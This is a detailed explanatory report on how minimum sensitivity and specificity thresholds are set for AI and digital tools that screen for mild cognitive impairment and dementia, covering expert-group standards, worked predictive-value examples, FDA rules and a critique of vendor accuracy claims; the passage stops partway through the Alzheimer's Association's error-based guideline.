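# Accuracy thresholds for AI tools that screen for cognitive impairment: how they are set and why models miss them

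## Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of mild cognitive impairment

Cognitive screening uses a short test or existing records to identify people whose memory or thinking may have declined, so that a clinician can examine them properly. For decades, people took these tests on paper in a few minutes, with tasks such as drawing a clock, remembering three words and naming the date. Developers now build software that does part of this work by scoring tablet tests, analysing recorded speech or searching medical records for signs of decline. Screening is meant to detect dementia and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a milder condition that sometimes precedes dementia.

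Every AI tool that screens for cognitive impairment misses some impaired people and flags some healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A tool's acceptance threshold is the lowest sensitivity and specificity at which it counts as fit for a stated use. Expert groups have published such minimums, but people in the field disagree about where they should come from.

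### Between normal ageing and dementia

Dementia is a group of symptoms that occur together. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* lists loss of memory, language and problem-solving among them, and counts them as dementia only when they are severe enough to interfere with daily activities. Alzheimer's disease accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of cases. Damaged blood vessels and several rarer brain diseases cause most of the rest, often in combination with Alzheimer's.

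Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in thinking or memory that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Someone with MCI may take longer to pay bills than they used to, or make more mistakes when cooking a familiar meal, but still manage without much help.

Most specialists use the four criteria in *The diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer’s disease* (Albert, DeKosky and colleagues, 2011). The patient, someone who knows the patient well, or a clinician must be concerned about a change in the patient's cognition. The patient must perform worse in at least one area of cognition than their age and education would predict, but must still function independently and not have dementia. The first criterion matters because it separates decline from lifelong weakness, so a poor memory that a person has always had does not count as MCI.

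A specialist takes a history, talks to a relative where possible, and tests five areas: memory, attention, language, visuospatial skill and executive function (planning, reasoning, switching between tasks). The specialist then compares each score with those of healthy people of similar age and schooling. Albert and colleagues put typical MCI scores 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below that group's average, but call the range "guidelines and not cutoff scores". If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of healthy people score more than one standard deviation below average on any single test, and about 7% score more than 1.5 below, so a low score alone is weak evidence of impairment.

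Other diagnostic criteria set the boundary slightly differently. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 calls mild cognitive impairment "mild neurocognitive disorder" and expects scores between 1 and 2 standard deviations below average, with dementia typically starting at 2 (Hessen, 2025, *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination*). The World Health Organization's ICD-11 largely follows the DSM-5. Hessen favours a stricter method that requires two low scores in the same area of cognition. Healthy older adults often get one low score in a long set of tests, but one study found that fewer than 5% got two in the same area.

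No laboratory test can establish whether a person has MCI. Albert and colleagues stress that it is hard to draw sharp boundaries between normal cognition and MCI, or between MCI and dementia, and that clinicians must use their judgment. This matters for AI tools because researchers usually use a specialist's diagnosis as the reference standard, marking a tool right or wrong against it, and that diagnosis is sometimes mistaken.

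MCI also has many causes, and its course varies. According to Hessen, around 10% of patients with an average age of 74 progress to dementia each year, compared with 1% to 2% of people that age in general. Others with MCI stay stable for years or return to normal, particularly when the cause was depression, poor sleep, a medication or a vitamin deficiency. The possibility of recovery is one argument for finding MCI early. Another is lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid protein from the brain and may slow decline in early Alzheimer's disease, though its long-term benefit, side effects and cost remain in question.

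### How many older people have it

Prevalence is the share of a tested group that has the condition, and published estimates for MCI vary widely. Salari and colleagues (2025), in *The global prevalence of mild cognitive impairment in geriatric population*, pooled 51 studies of 287,689 older people and estimated a prevalence of 23.7% (95% confidence interval 18.6% to 29.6%). Individual studies ranged from 1.7% in Egypt to 93% in Nepal. The pooled figure may be too high, because larger studies tended to find lower rates and a statistical check suggested publication bias. An earlier worldwide analysis by Bai and colleagues (2022), *Worldwide prevalence of mild cognitive impairment among community dwellers*, included people aged 50 and over. *Cognitive Ageing in Africa*, a review of studies from nine African countries, cites their estimate as 15.56% and found a prevalence of 20.0% in those countries.

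National samples are easier to interpret. Manly, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US*, gave an hour of tests to 3,496 people aged 65 and over and interviewed someone who knew them. They classified 22% as having MCI and 10% as having dementia. Dementia prevalence rose from 3% at ages 65 to 69 to 35% at 90 and over, while MCI prevalence rose only from 22% to 27%. MCI was more common among people who had not finished high school (30%) than among college graduates (21%). *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* describes a version of the same protocol in Northern Ireland, which gave estimates of 15.8% for MCI and 6.2% for dementia. Hessen cites a representative Norwegian study in which 35.6% of people over 70 had MCI.

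Much of this spread comes from how researchers define a case. In the African review, studies that relied on test scores alone found nearly three times the prevalence of studies that applied clinical criteria. Manly and colleagues guarded against this by counting a person with one impaired area as normal unless that person or their informant had noticed a problem. The review *Epidemiology of Cognitive Impairments* reports that prevalence ranged from 3% to 11% when researchers applied a common definition to data from 11 cohorts. Twenty per cent is therefore a fair working figure for people over 65, and 10% is realistic under a strict definition.

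### The kinds of AI tool

Digital cognitive assessments are the tools most similar to the paper tests. The patient takes a cognitive test on a computer, tablet or phone, and the software scores it, with or without machine learning. One example is the Digital Clock and Recall, from Linus Health. *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening* describes it as a three-to-five-minute test in which the patient learns three words, draws a clock with a stylus and recalls the words. An algorithm in the cloud then gives a score from 0 to 5. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, a Linus Health paper, Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026) cover a longer version that adds a questionnaire on health and lifestyle and turns the results into recommendations for the primary care doctor.

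Speech models analyze pauses, pronunciation and word choice in a recording, often of somebody describing a picture. Language models can process the free text of clinical notes, where a doctor may have described a patient's repeated questions or missed appointments without entering a diagnosis. Risk models use structured health record data, such as age, schooling, diagnoses and prescriptions, and require no test.

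These inputs differ widely, but the output is usually a score or a probability. Someone then has to choose a cut-off, the value at which a result changes from negative to positive. Once the cut-off is set, the same small table describes any tool's performance.

### One table, 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 older people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and that 20% of them are impaired.

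| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Negative result | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table. The test correctly identifies 160 of the 200 impaired people, a sensitivity of 80%, and misses 40. It correctly clears 680 of the 800 unimpaired people, a specificity of 85%, and wrongly flags the other 120, a false-positive rate of 15%.

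A patient or doctor who has a test result needs the rows of the table, which show how likely that result is to be correct. Of the 280 people with a positive result, 160 are impaired, so a positive result is correct 57% of the time (the positive predictive value). Of the 720 with a negative result, 680 are unimpaired, so a negative result is correct 94% of the time (the negative predictive value).

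Now let 10% of the 1,000 be impaired and leave the test alone. It finds 80 of the 100 impaired people and raises 135 false alarms among the 900 others. A positive result is now right 80 times in 215, or 37% of the time. Nothing about the test has got worse. There are simply fewer impaired people to find and more healthy people to alarm by mistake. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

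The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. For a positive result, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 80 ÷ 15, or about 5.3. Multiplying the odds that a person has the condition before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. At 20% prevalence, a positive result raises the odds from 1:4 to 5.3:4, a probability of 57%. At 10% prevalence, it raises them from 1:9 to 5.3:9, a probability of 37%.

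Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is a poor guide by comparison. It is 84% in the first example, but labelling all 1,000 people healthy would be 80% accurate and detect no one with impairment. At 10% prevalence, doing so would be 90% accurate, which is higher than the real test's accuracy.

### Moving the cut-off

In a study of a real risk model, sensitivity and specificity depended heavily on the cut-off. Ye and Peng (2026), in *AI-assisted screening for mild cognitive impairment using routine EHR data*, trained a model on the records of outpatients aged 60 and over in Zhejiang, China, and tested it on 640 patients held out from training. Of these, 126 had MCI, or about 20%, as in the worked example. The model gave each patient a probability of MCI. With the cut-off at 0.50, it found only 36 of the 126 and raised 17 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity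 of 97%. Its overall accuracy was 83%, only slightly higher than the 80% it would have scored by classifying every patient as healthy.

Ye and Peng then lowered the cut-off to 0.159 without changing the model. Sensitivity rose to 80% and specificity fell to 75%. The model detected about 101 cases, 65 more than before, but it also wrongly flagged about 128 healthy patients, 111 more than before. The positive predictive value dropped from 68% to 44%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a less favourable result for a high-sensitivity setting, with sensitivity of about 82% and specificity of about 64%, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

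The area under the curve (AUC) did not change, because it does not depend on any single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. Ye and Peng's model had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that if a patient with MCI and a patient without it are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher probability of MCI 85% of the time. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic can't act on it, because the same model misses seven in ten cases at one cut-off and two in ten at another.

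It also matters where the test patients come from. Ye and Peng tested their model on 640 patients from the same health centres as the patients in the training data, and they note that it still needs external validation. This means testing the finished model, including its cut-off, on people from a source that was not used to build it.

Paper tests involve the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Fink, Hemmy and Linskens (2020), in *Diagnosis and Treatment of Clinical Alzheimer's-Type Dementia*, reviewed studies that used clock drawing to tell Alzheimer's-type dementia from normal cognition. On one common 10-point scale, flagging everyone who scored below 10 gave a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 42%. Flagging only those who scored below 8 gave a sensitivity of 74% to 88% and a specificity of 63% to 88%, depending on the study.

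A fixed cut-off can also perform differently across groups. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a 30-point paper test, and 24 is a common cut-off. In one study in the same review, that cut-off detected every case of dementia among people with a middle-school education but correctly cleared only 59% of the healthy people in that group. Among people with a college education, it detected 83% of cases and cleared all the healthy people. This is probably because people with less schooling score lower whether or not they are ill.

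Some researchers use two cut-offs and treat the scores between them as uncertain. *Primary care detection of Alzheimer’s disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* included the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, another 30-point paper test, among its comparison tests, and applied it both with a single cut-off at 26 and with two, at 24 and 26. Using two cut-offs can reduce errors among the people who get a clear answer, but those with uncertain scores still need another test.

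### Who takes the test, and for what

Clinicians use these tools in three situations, and an accuracy that is adequate in one may be useless in another.

Screening in the strict sense means testing people who have no symptoms, such as everyone over 65 who comes in for a yearly check-up. Prevalence then matches that of the general older population, or is lower if people with known problems are excluded, and false alarms can easily outnumber the cases found. The criteria for MCI also require that somebody has noticed a change, so even an accurate low score does not yet amount to MCI if nobody is worried about the person.

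When a patient or a relative notices a problem, such as trouble finding words, a doctor may test the patient to decide whether to refer them. Impairment is more common in this group than among people screened without a concern, so a positive result is more likely to be correct.

The third use is to support a diagnosis, typically in a memory clinic where a specialist already suspects a disorder. If half the patients are impaired, 84% of the positive results from the test in the worked example are correct. But only 81% of its negative results are correct, down from 94%, so nearly one in five patients sent home because of a negative result would be impaired.

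Thompson, Gaster and Hammers (2025), in *Acceptable standards for clinic‐based digital cognitive assessments*, classify the uses of these tools slightly differently. Their workgroup, convened by the industry-backed Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, considered tools for the first detection of impairment, for diagnostic support, and for describing a patient's pattern of strengths and weaknesses to help identify the cause. All three uses take place in a clinic, and the workgroup wants developers to validate a tool in the population that will use it.

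Studies also differ in what they count as a case. Ye and Peng excluded people with dementia and looked for MCI alone. Many others look for cognitive impairment, meaning either MCI or dementia. The Alzheimer's Association's *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments*, in preparation for primary care, uses the same definition. Dementia is much easier to detect than MCI. In one of the clock-drawing studies that Fink and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity was 100% for moderate Alzheimer's-type dementia, about 80% for mild dementia and between 33% and 44% for very mild dementia.

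The mix of cases can therefore change a tool's overall sensitivity considerably. If a test catches 95% of dementia cases and 60% of MCI cases, its sensitivity for cognitive impairment is 71% at the American proportions of 22 people with MCI for every 10 with dementia. In a clinic where those proportions are reversed, its sensitivity would be 84%, but it would still miss four in ten of the people with MCI.

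## Minimum accuracy figures agreed by expert groups

Digital cognitive assessments are hard for clinics to compare because one company may report sensitivity for dementia and another for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and each chooses its own cut-off and test patients. Several expert groups have therefore agreed on minimum accuracy thresholds that every product with the same use should reach.

### The case for a fixed minimum

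The newest figures respond to a problem described in the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *CEOi Digital Cognitive Assessments Workgroup*. Digital tests are multiplying, and their accuracy data vary so much in amount and quality that clinicians cannot easily choose the right test for a given use. When the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease (2026) announced its standards, Louisa Thompson of Brown University, who co-led the workgroup, said that until then the field had "no shared definition of what a 'good measure' looks like".

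A published minimum lets developers plan the number of participants and the cut-off for a validation study around the accuracy it has to show, before they test the first patient. Buyers can also ask every vendor whether its tool meets the minimum.

Without a common minimum, buyers depend heavily on comparisons that companies run themselves, and these are easy to dispute. *Clarifying comparative claims in digital cognitive assessment* objects to one such comparison, a Linus Health study that ranked the company's Digital Clock and Recall above Cognivue Clarity, a competing computerised test. It points out that the study combined each test's best variable with the patient's age, although Cognivue's scores already allow for age. It adds that one of the study's own analyses placed the two tests within the range that counts as equivalent. With a fixed figure, a company could still design a study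 to favour its own test, but the result would be compared with the agreed minimum instead of a competitor the company had chosen.

If clinicians start using blood tests for Alzheimer's disease and some perform poorly, they may also lose trust in all of them. Suzanne Schindler, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, made this argument in *By Setting Standards, Experts Aim to Tame a Wild West*, an article on the research news site Alzforum.

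*Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum* cites a review in which 22 of 46 digital tests for MCI and dementia had both sensitivity and specificity above 80%. A minimum of 80% on both measures would therefore exclude about half of the tests, and the newest standards require more than 80% specificity.

### The 2025 standards for digital tests

Thompson and colleagues published the initiative's standards for digital cognitive assessments in December 2025, and the initiative announced them the following month. The standards set a separate pair of minimum accuracy figures for each of three uses.

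| Use | Task | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Test length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Identify cognitive impairment | 80% | 85% | About 3 to 5 minutes |
| Diagnostic support | Support a diagnosis of MCI | 85% | 90% | About 10 to 20 minutes |
| Profile of strengths and weaknesses | Tell MCI due to Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition | 85% | 90% | A more comprehensive test |

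The test lengths come from Linus Health's (2026) summary of the standards. That summary calls the third pair of figures an "example benchmark", but the initiative lists all three pairs as minimum accuracy thresholds.

The earlier worked example used the detection figures for 1,000 older people, 200 of them impaired, and 57% of positive results were correct. In the same group, a tool at the diagnostic-support minimum would miss 30 impaired people instead of 40 and raise 80 false alarms instead of 120, and 68% of its positive results would be correct. In a memory clinic where half the patients are impaired, 89% of that tool's positive results and 86% of its negative results would be correct.

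In all three pairs, specificity is 5 points higher than sensitivity, a choice that favors avoiding false alarms over avoiding missed cases. Among those 1,000 people, raising specificity by 5 points would spare 40 healthy people a false alarm, while raising sensitivity by 5 points would find only 10 more impaired people. Whether that choice is right depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to worry a healthy person.

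The figures for the third use have a more serious weakness, because they measure how well a test distinguishes MCI due to Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. Doctors order a cognitive profile to learn what is causing a patient's impairment, so the test needs to distinguish Alzheimer's MCI from MCI with other causes, such as damaged blood vessels or depression. A test that detected every kind of MCI equally well could meet the minimum without being able to tell the causes apart.

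Besides the percentages, the initiative wants digital tests to perform at least as well as established non-digital ones, and developers to validate them in diverse, well-characterised groups of people. The announcement does not specify which paper test or reference standard to use for each purpose. Both choices affect the measured accuracy. For example, a tool may agree well with another short test but much less well with a specialist's full assessment.

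People from universities, clinics, companies, non-profit organisations and patient groups agreed these figures. They included Christa Studzinski, head of external relations at a Canadian research organisation, according to the Ontario Brain Institute's *OBI Contributes to New Global Standards for Digital Cognitive Assessments* (2026).

### Testing at home

The standards apply only to supervised tests in a clinic, although much of the appeal of digital testing is that people could do it at home. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's description of the project mentions both clinical and remote settings. But in August 2026, *Clinical implementation of digital cognitive assessments* (Tariot, Gitelman and Govia, 2026) set out the initiative's advice on putting the tests into practice, and it again covered only supervised tests in clinics. The initiative does not appear to have published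 minimums for unsupervised home testing since.

Using the clinic figures for tests taken at home would be risky. A tool that is accurate in a clinic may be less accurate at home, where there may be no one to notice that the patient has misheard an instruction or that a spouse is helping with the answers.

A separate group of researchers has proposed criteria for self-administered tests that screen for MCI in primary care and the community. *Evaluating digital cognitive tests for clinical use in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) applied them to studies published between 2012 and 2025 and found 79 such tests, of which four met the criteria. Many studies used unrepresentative or preselected participants and reported accuracy inconsistently. The criteria include representative sampling and accuracy figures adjusted for prevalence, so an accurate test can fail because its developers have not done the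 kind of study the criteria require.

### Where the numbers come from

The initiative announced its digital figures without explaining how the workgroup set them. The best clues are in earlier standards, particularly those for blood tests, because the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation describes the initiative's blood-test workgroup as the blueprint for the digital one.

An 80% minimum dates back to at least 1998. *Consensus report of the Working Group on: "Molecular and Biochemical Markers of Alzheimer's Disease"* (Davies, Resnick and colleagues, 1998) specified that an ideal biomarker, a measurable biological sign of Alzheimer's disease, should have sensitivity above 80% for detecting the disease and specificity above 80% for distinguishing other dementias. The report also called for researchers to validate the biomarker in patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by examining brain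 tissue, and for at least two independent studies to support it.

That specificity figure concerns people with other dementias, who are much harder to distinguish from Alzheimer's patients than healthy people are. It is therefore harder to meet than the same percentage in a screening study. It also reflects how well a test identifies the cause of impairment, which the 2025 profile figures do not cover. It is unclear whether the 80% sensitivity figure from 2025 was based on the 80% set in 1998, since two committees could easily have chosen the same round number independently.

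The initiative's blood-test standards give clearer reasons. Schindler, Galasko and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptable performance of blood biomarker tests of amyloid pathology*, considered tests for amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Their reference standard was amyloid PET, a brain scan that shows the deposits. They set separate figures for two uses:

- **Triage**, where a scan or a spinal fluid test follows a positive result, requires a sensitivity of at least 90%. Specificity should be at least 85% in primary care, and at least 75% to 85% in specialist care, depending on what follow-up testing is available.
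- **Confirmation**, where no further test follows, requires about 90% for both, because that is how well spinal fluid tests perform.

The confirmation figure was chosen to match the accuracy of the spinal fluid test that doctors already use. This is easy to defend, since a patient loses little accuracy by having a blood sample taken instead of a lumbar puncture. But it also means the blood test can be wrong about as often as the older test. Schindler told Alzforum that many people don't realise the spinal fluid test is only about 90% sensitive and specific.

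For triage tests, the workgroup set a higher minimum for sensitivity than for specificity. It could tolerate more false alarms because a second test will catch many of them, but nobody follows up a patient whom the first test wrongly clears.

A digital detection test is also a first step before a fuller examination, yet its minimum sensitivity is only 80%. This may be because the digital workgroup also aimed to match existing tests, in this case short paper tests, which often miss mild impairment. If so, the 80% minimum is based more on what short tests can currently do than on what patients need.

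The blood-test workgroup also chose two cut-offs, as some researchers do with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). Patients who score between them need a scan or a spinal fluid test, and according to Alzforum no more than 15% to 20% of results should fall in that range. A test that leaves the hardest fifth of patients unclassified will reach 90% more easily than one that must classify everyone, so a fair comparison should also include the share of uncertain results.

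In a comment on the Alzforum article, Jérôme Braudeau of the company AgenT showed how much a test's accuracy can depend on what it is used for. One type of amyloid PET scan detects plaques later found at autopsy with 92% sensitivity and 100% specificity. When researchers used it to predict which patients with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia, sensitivity was 67% and specificity was 71%.

### The Alzheimer's Association's blood-test guideline

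The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, published its own blood-test guideline a year after the initiative's standards. The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) covers patients with cognitive impairment in specialist memory care. It requires at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity for a blood test used for triage, and at least 90% for both if the test replaces a scan or a spinal fluid test. These figures are close to the initiative's for specialist care, with triage specificity set at the lower end of the initiative's range.

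The Alzheimer's Association followed a stricter procedure. According to the draft it released for comment in May 2025, the panel set its thresholds before assessing the evidence, as the Association also did for its draft guideline on cognitive tests. Panel members then discussed the results without knowing the brands, which were labelled "Test 1", "Test 2" and so on. The Association's methodologists managed conflicts of interest under rules written beforehand.

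*Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup* (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the review covered 31 blood tests in 49 studies. According to the draft, average sensitivity across studies ranged from 49% for the worst test to 92% for the best, and specificity from 53% to 97%. Five tests met the figures for triage. Only one of those, a Washington University test that is not on sale, also met the figures for confirmation. A very similar commercial version exists.

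The draft also shows that applying a fixed figure takes judgment. Two of the five tests had average sensitivities just below the 90% minimum, at 89.0% and 89.5%. Most of the underlying studies had chosen their cut-offs with Youden's index, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This method gives the two equal weight, which is wrong for a triage test. When the methodologists held specificity at the permitted 75%, the sensitivity of both tests rose above 94%, so both could meet the minimum with a cut-off suited to triage.

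A third test passed with a sensitivity of 90.1%, based on 397 people. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 97%, so its true sensitivity could be far below the minimum. If the panel had required the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, all five tests would have failed. A minimum needs a rule for uncertainty, because without one a test can pass on a lucky result from a small study while another narrowly fails in a large, careful one.

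The panel also excluded 84 studies that analysed impaired and unimpaired people together. Such groups tend to contain many people with very little amyloid and many with a lot, and a test looks more accurate when few people are in between.

### What the law requires

None of these figures is binding in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many digital cognitive tests under a 2015 rule, titled *Computerized cognitive assessment aid* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. As of July 2026, the rule set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The company must summarise its testing in the product's labelling, but needs to include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values only "if available".

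The rule covers prescription software that interprets a person's scores on a set of cognitive tasks. The labelling must warn that the product does not identify the presence or absence of a clinical diagnosis and is not a stand-alone diagnostic. The rule fits the initiative's detection use fairly well but fits the diagnostic-support use badly, because it also excludes products intended as an additional aid to diagnosis. A company that sells a test to support a diagnosis of MCI may therefore need a different legal route.

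Many products under the rule are also exempt from premarket notification, in which a company shows the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The exemption does not cover products that diagnose specific conditions and rely on sight, hearing or use of the hand. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists premarket notification as the submission type for one group of these tests, screening aids for adults aged 55 and over. Even for this group, the legal test is similarity to an older product, which sets no minimum accuracy.

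### How companies and researchers cite the figures

Because the law does not set a minimum accuracy, the expert groups' figures influence practice only if buyers ask for them and developers quote them. Developers have begun to quote them, sometimes imprecisely.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Plasma p-tau217 for Detecting Pathological Cerebrospinal Fluid Changes* reports a blood-test model with 93% sensitivity and 73% specificity, and describes this as very similar to what the initiative requires of a screening tool. But 73% is below the lowest specificity the initiative accepts for triage. The participants were also cognitively unimpaired, and Schindler has said that the workgroup did not consider such people in its recommendations.

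In May 2026 Linus Health announced that its digital tests "meet or surpass" the initiative's new benchmarks, but several numbers in the same announcement contradict this claim.

| Use | Linus Health's result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Digital Assessment of Cognition | 90.7% | 100% | 80% and 85% |
| Detection | Digital Clock and Recall | 80% | 73% | 80% and 85% |
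| Diagnostic support | Digital Assessment of Cognition | 82.9% | 100% | 85% and 90% |
| Profile | Digital Clock and Recall with an amyloid model | 83% | 85% | 85% and 90% |

Only the test in the first row meets both minimums, and it takes about seven minutes, longer than the three to five the company gives for detection. The Digital Clock and Recall is short enough, at under three minutes, but its specificity is 12 points too low. Among 1,000 older people of whom 200 are impaired, it would raise 216 false alarms, compared with 120 at the minimum specificity. For diagnostic support, the company concedes that the test only "approaches" the sensitivity figure.

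Linus Health says the Digital Clock and Recall had higher sensitivity and overall accuracy than the MoCA and two other paper tests, in research it planned to present in July 2026. The initiative asks digital tests to do at least as well as paper tests and to reach 85% specificity. This test may meet one requirement but not the other, and a clinic that now uses a worse paper test might still reasonably buy it.

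*Semi-Supervised Clustering for Identification of MCI and Dementia Cohorts* (Schulman, Jannati and colleagues, 2026) describes how Linus Health produced the impressive result in the first row. In the Digital Assessment of Cognition, a patient learns six words, names as many animals as possible in a minute, repeats digits backwards and then tries to remember the words. The researchers had scores from 1,189 people without a diagnosis and 248 people with one. Their model sorted people, mostly from the larger set, into groups with similar scores. The researchers used 173 of the diagnosed people to work out which groups were unimpaired, had MCI or had dementia, and kept the other 75 to test the model.

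A clear strength of this study is that specialists made the diagnoses, whereas many studies of digital tests rely on another short test. But the 75 people were a random part of the same diagnosed group, so this was not external validation, although the company's announcement calls them an "independent test set". The study also excluded several groups, such as people whose first language was not English and people with major depression. Schulman and colleagues call validation in an unselected primary care group "the essential next step".

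The group of 75 is also too small to show whether the test passes or fails. Calculating from the published percentages gives 21 unimpaired people, 35 with MCI and 19 with dementia. The 100% specificity means that the model correctly cleared all 21 unimpaired people, but the true figure could be as low as 84% (the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval), just under the detection minimum. The 82.9% sensitivity for MCI means that the model detected 29 of the 35 people with MCI, and one more correct result would have raised the figure above 85%.

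### Industry's part in setting the figures

Companies helped to write the initiative's standards for both blood tests and digital tests, so it is fair to ask whether they chose figures that suited their own products. The initiative is an organisation of business leaders from industries including drugs, diagnostics, caregiving and finance. Alzforum lists C2N Diagnostics, Quanterix and Roche among the members of the blood-test workgroup, along with Biogen, Eisai and Eli Lilly. These include companies that sell the tests and companies with a stake in the drugs that patients may receive after a positive result.

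Schindler, who co-led that group, sees its mixed membership as an achievement. She told Alzforum that the initiative "brought people together who don't normally talk to each other" and got them all to agree. The initiative also emphasises the range of people in its digital workgroup, but the workgroup's leaders do not appear to have answered the objection directly. Broad membership makes it harder for one company to dictate the result, but the companies may still share an interest in a figure that some of their products can reach.

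The Association's review offers better evidence that the blood-test figures were not simply a favour to the companies. Two of the five tests that passed for triage belong to C2N. But the draft also lists tests from Quanterix, Roche and Eli Lilly among the 26 that either fell short or had too little evidence behind them, so several members of the workgroup had agreed to standards that their own tests did not then meet. (The review did not include Roche's latest test.)

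Blinding kept the Association's panel members from favouring a brand when they judged the results. The choice of 90% and 75% was still not independent of the initiative, because five of the people who reported the Association's work, including Schindler, had also signed the initiative's standards. Experts who have spent years studying these tests also know roughly how well the tests perform before setting a minimum. Outsiders could check such a figure more easily if the group also published how many missed patients and false alarms it would accept, and why.

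## Accuracy requirements worked out from tolerable errors

A test's minimum sensitivity and specificity determine how many impaired people it may miss and how many healthy people it may wrongly flag. Expert groups usually publish only the minimum percentages. Some statisticians and guideline writers instead decide how many errors of each kind a clinic could tolerate, then calculate the sensitivity and specificity needed to stay within those limits.

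### Why start with the errors

The same mistake does more harm in some clinics than in others. A missed case may leave a curable cause, such as a vitamin deficiency, untreated, and a false alarm may leave a patient worrying for months while they wait for a specialist. A false alarm does little harm if the next step is a longer test the following week, and much more if it is a lumbar puncture.

Weighing these harms can justify very unequal requirements for sensitivity and specificity. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and 30% specificity. It would spare 30% of people without the condition further testing and miss only one in a thousand of those who have it. Many clinics would welcome such a test, but it would fall far short of a fixed minimum of 85% specificity.

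Deciding on tolerable errors in advance also makes a weak result harder to oversell, because researchers who have never said what accuracy they need can call almost any result promising. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published accuracy studies, in which only 12% reported a statistical test of a hypothesis and no more than 11% justified their sample size. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner had already argued in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (2007) that early trials of screening markers should test whether a marker reaches the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify the next stage of development. To set those minimums, researchers have to state the prevalence and how serious each type of error is.

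### From a test's role to its minimum accuracy

The method that Korevaar and colleagues propose begins with the clinic. Researchers write down which condition the test should find, who will take it, where, and which other tests those patients have before or after it. They then assign the test one of four roles:

- **Triage:** it comes before an existing test and decides who needs that test.
- **Add-on:** it comes after an existing test and makes the overall result more accurate.
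- **Replacement:** it takes the place of an existing test, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier.
- **New test:** it opens a route to treatment that did not exist before, such as screening people whom nobody screened.

A triage test usually needs high sensitivity, as in the blood-test standards. An add-on test usually needs higher specificity, because treatment may follow directly. A replacement should normally be at least as sensitive and specific as the old test. Lord, St John and colleagues (2019), in *Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use*, also recommend using existing tests as the benchmark when a new test's advantage is something other than accuracy, such as its cost.

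One AI tool can have several of these roles. A five-minute tablet test is a triage test if clinicians use it to decide who sees a neurologist, a replacement if the clinic drops its paper test, and a new test if the clinic never screened anyone before. The tool may therefore need to meet a different minimum accuracy for each role.

The next step is to estimate how many of the people taking the test will have the condition, and to trace what will happen to them after each result. The researchers then ask two questions about every 100 people: how many missed cases are acceptable, and how many false alarms? The minimums follow by division:

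minimum sensitivity = 1 − (tolerable missed cases ÷ people with the condition)

minimum specificity = 1 − (tolerable false alarms ÷ people without the condition)

Korevaar and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of children with sore throats. About 35 in every 100 such children have a streptococcal infection, which needs antibiotics, and the others have a virus. The study's researchers wanted a symptom checklist that doctors could use to decide whom to treat without a laboratory test. At least 60 of every 100 children were getting antibiotics, and the goal was to reduce that to 40. A checklist with 85% sensitivity would lead to about 30 prescriptions for infected children. That leaves 10 for the 65 uninfected children, which requires a specificity of about 85%.

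Only the specificity in this example comes from a limit on errors. The researchers based the 85% sensitivity on expert opinion, as several experts thought that such methods should detect at least 80% to 90% of infections.

Korevaar and colleagues also require the lower confidence limits for both sensitivity and specificity to be above the minimum. Fixed minimums often lack such a rule for uncertainty. In the sore-throat study, one of six checklists had sensitivity and specificity above 85%, but the lower confidence limits were not, so the researchers rejected all six. A test that fails in this way may still be useful, since the study may have been too small or the test may suit a different role.

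Meeting this rule takes a large study. If a test's true sensitivity is 92%, researchers need 179 people with the condition to show that it exceeds 85%. At 35% prevalence, they would have to recruit about 511 people to find that many. For an AI tool meant for a population in which 10% are impaired, they would have to recruit 1,790. The test set behind Linus Health's best result contained only 54 impaired people.

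### Five missed cases and ten false alarms

The Alzheimer's Association used this kind of reasoning in its draft guideline on cognitive tests, released for comment in mid-2025. The guideline is for American primary care and covers people aged 55 and over. Its panel agreed to accept 5 missed cases and 10 false alarms among every 100 people tested, and to assume that 34.2% of those tested have cognitive impairment.

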